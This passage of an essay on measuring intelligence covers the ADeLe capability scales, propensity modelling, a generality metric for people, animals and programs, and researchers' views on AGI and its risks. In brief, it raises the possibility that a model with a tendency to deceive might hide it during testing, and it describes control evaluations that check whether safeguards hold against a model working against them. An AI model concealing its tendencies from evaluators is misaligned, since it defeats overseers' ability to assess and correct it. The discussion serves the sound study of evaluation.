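This method depends on a language model's ratings of the questions. To check them, five people rated a sample of questions and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. DeepSeek-V3, from a different company, reached 0.83, and its ratings predicted success almost as well. There were still some odd errors. For example, GPT-4o gave a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation a level 4 for knowledge of applied science, while the people thought it needed none.

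GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, so it might have rated a question as easy because it could answer it. The developers looked for a correlation between its disagreements with the human raters and its wrong answers, and found almost none on average. On individual scales the correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, so some of the ratings may still be biased. These checks are reassuring but not independent, because the method's developers ran them.

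Another objection is that the scales come largely from human psychology, and a machine's abilities may not divide up in the same way. The developers left out some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, that they thought unhelpful for AI. They accept that every such list reflects a culture, and they want scales that people can understand. They also tested two rival classifications, including Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals, and both predicted success much less accurately. This is a good reason to use the ADeLe scales, but accurate prediction does not establish that a language model has a distinct capability corresponding to each scale.

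The scales also overlap. Two pairs correlate above 0.8, and both include "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction". The developers reply that the overlap partly reflects their choice of benchmarks, and that some questions are still high on one scale and low on the other. But they concede in the supplement that the estimated abilities depend on which demands tend to occur together in the questions. So the claim that an ability is independent of the test needs qualifying. Adding copies of the hard questions would not change Llama's estimated ability of 4.3, but using different science questions that also required more logic might change it.

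The age of the tested models is a more practical problem. The strongest of the 15 was OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, and AI companies have since released far stronger models. ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but its question set contains very few good questions above level 5. A current model would probably succeed at every level, so there would be no level at which its success rate fell to 50%. ADeLe's developers propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, which would leave the old ratings intact, but someone would still have to find questions that difficult.

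### Tendencies, safety and regulation

A capable system can still fail or do harm because of its tendencies, which the programme calls propensities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that propensities need different mathematics from capabilities, because more of a capability is never worse, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak.

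Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10. Success requires a level of risk aversion inside an "ideal band", with a lower and an upper limit:

chance of success ∝ σ(a(tendency − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − tendency))

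Here *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and the researchers scale the result so that the chance of success reaches 100% in the middle. If there is no upper limit, the second factor becomes 1, which leaves the ordinary formula for a capability.

The researchers tested four tendencies: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They pushed models from six families towards or away from each tendency, then gave them multiple-choice questions easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. These results show that the method can detect tendencies that experimenters have induced. A tendency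 to deceive would be harder to measure, because a model with that tendency might hide it during a test.

Some of the developers nevertheless see the most promise in safety. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's secondary authors, who admits to being biased, singles out propensities as a useful addition to alignment and control evaluations. Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold even if a model worked against them.

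The same ideas bear on regulation, a growing part of Hernández-Orallo's work. He sits on the EU AI Office's scientific panel and has worked on a 2026 paper in *Science* about proportionality in AI risk evaluations. Zhou and colleagues complain that safety evaluations often refer to capability levels that nobody has properly defined or put on a scale. This matters if a rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain level, because a threshold based on an average score would move whenever the mix of questions changed. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", and the developers suggest that ability profiles could help measure that.

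## Is intelligence one thing or many, and how general is AI?

Halina, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo all think that intelligence takes many forms and that humans are a poor standard for measuring it. Halina concludes that no single scale can rank minds by intelligence. Hernández-Orallo thinks one can still measure how general a mind is, and in 2021 he, Cheke and others published a formula for this. The formula works best within one kind of test. It can't yet be used to measure how general today's AI is overall, because the result depends on which tasks one picks and how one defines their difficulty.

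### Halina and the digger wasp

Halina gives the fullest account of her position in a book manuscript, *Kinds of Intelligence*, which attacks what she calls the "Standard View". On this view, an intelligent animal can achieve its goals in many different situations because it imagines, plans and reasons about causes. Other animals are said only to look intelligent, because they rely on innate programs or on associative learning, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, and their behaviour breaks down when circumstances change.

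The stock example is the digger wasp. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow. In the 19th century, the naturalist Jean Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again, and according to the popular account she did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cited the wasp as a case of "mindless mechanicity". He also called creatures that run on innate programs Darwinian, those that learn by trial and error Skinnerian, and those that try out actions in their heads first Popperian. People who hold the Standard View call an animal intelligent only after they have ruled out innate programs and trial-and-error learning as explanations for its behaviour.

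But the wasp story is largely a myth, as Halina explains, drawing on research by another philosopher, Fred Keijzer. Fabre himself noted that some wasps did not keep repeating the check. When two later entomologists tried the experiment, their wasps adapted after a few trials.

She argues mainly that the supposedly stupid mechanisms produce flexible behaviour. In one experiment, ducklings an hour out of the egg saw pairs of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. Later they preferred new pairs with the same relation. So through imprinting, a textbook instinct, they had learned an abstract relation and applied it to unfamiliar objects. Associative learning is also more powerful than its reputation suggests. People who are better at it tend to do better on tests of general intelligence, even after accounting for working memory and processing speed. And adults trying to get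 a reward out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap behave much as if they were following a learned rule, though they presumably know that unsupported objects fall.

On this view, controls like those for Romanes's cat are still worth running, but Halina denies that learning something by association shows an animal isn't intelligent. She also wants researchers to study mistakes more closely. There may be only one way to solve a problem, but there are many ways to get it wrong, so two animals that make the same errors probably think in similar ways.

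Perhaps few scientists hold the Standard View in so pure a form. Dennett's categories are nested, so a Popperian creature also has instincts and habits, and Halina reports that he left open which animals, if any, are purely Skinnerian. What she presents is evidence against a sharp boundary between intelligent and mechanical animals, but it is compatible with differences of degree, which she accepts.

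### Why not rank animals by flexibility?

Halina objects to ranking animals simply by how flexibly they behave, regardless of the mechanisms involved, because more is often not better. She cites a woman known as AJ, who remembered every day of her life for decades and found it "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Forgetting helps people to generalise. Children are more willing than adults to adopt an unfamiliar hypothesis, so they solve some problems that adults miss, but they run a greater risk of being wrong. For Halina, behaving intelligently means balancing such trade-offs, and the right balance depends on the animal's history and surroundings.

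Using humans as the standard for intelligence doesn't help, because the human and octopus lineages split about 600 million years ago and people tend to overrate their own rationality. Halina therefore treats "intelligence" as an umbrella term, which can point researchers towards a broad class of phenomena but is too vague for detailed work. She wants them to establish how brain and behaviour are related within one species before comparing several, and to break flexibility into separate dimensions, which may not vary together. In great-tailed grackles, for example, flexibility did not correlate with problem-solving ability or speed.

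She applies similar standards to machines. In a 2021 article, *Insightful artificial intelligence*, she discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. In her view, it can count as creative within a standard game of Go but can't transfer its skill to chess, or even to a non-standard version of Go.

*Mapping Intelligence*, which Halina, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo wrote with Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, proposed an alternative to ranking minds. This was an atlas that would cover humans, animals, AI systems, collectives and hybrids such as people with cognitive implants. An earlier map by Shanahan placed very different minds by human-likeness and consciousness, but without measurements. Another used test results, but only for three species of ape. The atlas would combine the breadth of the first with the data of the second, and let users draw many maps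 from the same measurements. A reader could then compare a rat's profile with a particular AI system's, instead of being told that AI has reached "the level of the rat". The research guide that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence now lists under the Atlas name sounds more modest.

Cheke seems to have written less than the other two about what intelligence is. In the competition paper with Crosby and colleagues, she and Halina argued for using animal tests on AI. They complained that AI researchers often borrow games that nobody designed to test a particular ability, and avoid tasks that look like toys even when AI fails them. Researchers also tend to train a new agent for each task, so a good average may describe an algorithm without describing any single agent, which matters a great deal when judging how general an agent is.

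### From evenness to a formula

Crosby and colleagues measured the generality of the 2019 competition entries by how evenly each scored across categories. For example, an agent that scores 40% in each of ten categories has a standard deviation of 0. An agent that is perfect in four categories and scores zero in the other six also averages 40%, but its standard deviation is 0.49, so it is less general. The organisers plotted each entry's average against its standard deviation, leaving out the introductory tasks, and drew a reference line for a "relatively general" agent. Only the top two entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, fell on the general side of the line.

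The simple measure doesn't account for differences in difficulty between categories. Hardly any entry could use tools, so a near-zero score there makes an agent's results look uneven even if it did as well as could be expected. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents with the same average score. One has fairly even scores across tasks but fails every problem in one domain, including the easy ones. The other has very uneven scores because it solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones. The second agent is the better generalist, but the simple measure favours the first.

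Their own metric starts from difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity gives more weight to successes on harder problems:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Spread and generality follow from these:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1/S

If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. The table applies the formula to three invented agents with the same capability, on problems of difficulty 0 to 10. The last column shows generality rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

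| Agent | Capability | M | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 4, nothing above | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves 40% at every difficulty | 4 | 20 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 6, everything above | 4 | 32 | 6.9 | −1 |

The formula reflects breadth as well. If a quarter of the problems at each level are geometry, an agent that can't do geometry will never solve more than 75% of even the easiest problems, so its curve can't have a clean cut-off. The gap affects the formula's result without anyone having to say which domain is missing.

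### People, rats and flower classifiers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to a wide range of old and new results. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet. They solved some difficult series of that kind but missed simple ones that followed another pattern, so they were very capable but less general than most of the people.

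Humans were also the most general in a test of recognising distorted pictures. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 60%, which none of the six neural networks managed. But on another benchmark, simple reinforcement-learning agents were more general than people of similar capability.

The ten rats in the study had to tell a new smell from up to 71 they had met before. If a rat's memory had a fixed capacity, the rat should do well until its memory was full and then fail. But the number of smells made only a modest difference, and average generality was low, at 0.28. Here the metric was useful for assessing the test rather than ranking the rats, because it cast doubt on whether the test measured what it was supposed to.

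The researchers also looked for a trade-off between capability and generality, because the psychologist Charles Spearman had proposed that general intelligence is less evident in abler groups. They found little sign of one. Among 496 people who did a maze test, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03.

### How much depends on the choice of difficulty?

The same paper suggests that a program's measured generality depends a good deal on how difficulty is defined. It includes 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. The researchers first called a flower difficult if the flowers most like it belonged to other species. They then based difficulty on how many conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The most general program was different under each definition, and the correlation between capability and generality changed from −0.32 to 0.11.

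Some generality scores also base a task's difficulty on how other subjects did. When the tasks most others failed are rated hardest, success tends to fall as difficulty rises, which raises the generality score. Orangutans averaged 0.74 on physical tasks rated this way, while people averaged 0.31 on the mazes, where difficulty came from the maze itself. Because difficulty was measured differently, these averages don't show that orangutans are more general than people.

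How general an agent appears also depends on the choice of tasks, as ADeLe's ability scores do. If nine-tenths of the easy problems were arithmetic, an agent that could only do arithmetic would look like a generalist on them. A set of only mazes can show only how general an agent is at mazes.

In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen, 2025), Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that difficulty is partly subjective. Making coffee is easy for a person and hard for a machine, he says, while the reverse may be true of a complex integral. He sees more agreement within a single task, since both people and language models do worse at addition as the numbers get longer. He hopes for a universal scale of difficulty. The letter series offer some support for this, because their difficulty was derived from a mathematical measure of computation and still predicted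 fairly well what people would find hard. But this is far from showing that tasks as different as making coffee and solving integrals can be placed on one scale.

He and Halina differ mainly over the value of generality. Like her, he thinks one ability can exist without another, and he proposed a list of 14 in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD. He doesn't define intelligence in his book on measuring it. But the 2021 paper's argument for generality assumes that an animal's problems are equally likely and equally rewarding, so that the animal does best by mastering the easy ones first. Halina would deny that real environments are like that. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, has a superb memory for where it has stored thousands of seeds but an ordinary memory for colours. Given suitable tests, the metric could classify this bird as a specialist,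 but it would not show that the bird is worse off than a generalist. Halina's point is that this depends on the bird's way of life. Cheke helped create the metric but has long stressed the pattern of results over the total, so her view is probably somewhere between theirs.

### Artificial general intelligence and its risks

Halina's most direct statement on AGI is *The limits of machine intelligence*, a September 2019 article she wrote with colleagues including Shevlin and Vold. They wrote that even the most ingenious AI systems fell "dramatically short" of the general intelligence of many animals. They saw no reason why AGI should be impossible in principle, and thought it too early to say whether it needed radically new methods. They suggested that if animal minds run largely on association, reinforcement learning might get most of the way to AGI, and bigger networks with more computing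 power might be enough.

Their description of AI is now out of date. A single language model can write, program and do advanced mathematics, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. A *Nature* commentary, discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, goes much further and argues that AI is already generally intelligent. It answers the objection that language models have no model of the world by arguing that having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances differed. One reader objected that general intelligence also requires a system to transfer knowledge across domains and form new goals.

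In the interview with Steffen, Hernández-Orallo said that language models were the first truly general AI systems but were not very capable. He compared them to an assistant whom one trusts with many simple errands, and said this had "nothing to do with AGI". The models have since become far more capable, so the comparison no longer fits, but the distinction between generality and capability still holds. The 2021 paper suggests that one might build general systems that are safer because their capability is limited. General systems should be more predictable too, since one that solves a hard problem should also solve the easier ones.

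Hernández-Orallo's web page lists a 2025 response called "New Definitions of AGI? This is our take". Some recent definitions require the abilities of a well-educated adult, whereas the 2021 paper treated generality as a matter of degree, with no human threshold. He also gave what he calls a "provocative" talk at Stanford in November 2025, "Eleven things we should NOT measure in AI". Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop that was probably the one where he spoke. The organisers had participants stand in different parts of the room to show how far they agreed with various claims, and found almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in AI.

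In 2023, Hernández-Orallo signed both the letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments and the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He nevertheless calls himself an optimist. He told Steffen that he doesn't necessarily think existential risks are very likely, but worries that nobody can estimate them. Astronomers can say roughly how often a large asteroid hits the Earth, but there is no comparable record for AI. He is less concerned about systems getting out of control than about people disagreeing over what to become, what to build and whether to give it rights. He worries most that people who leave their thinking to machines may lose the ability, or the motivation, to think for themselves.

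Halina and Cheke do not appear to have taken a public position on either letter. They come closest in *Mapping Intelligence*, where they and their co-authors say that safety concerns depend on a better analysis of the current state of AI.
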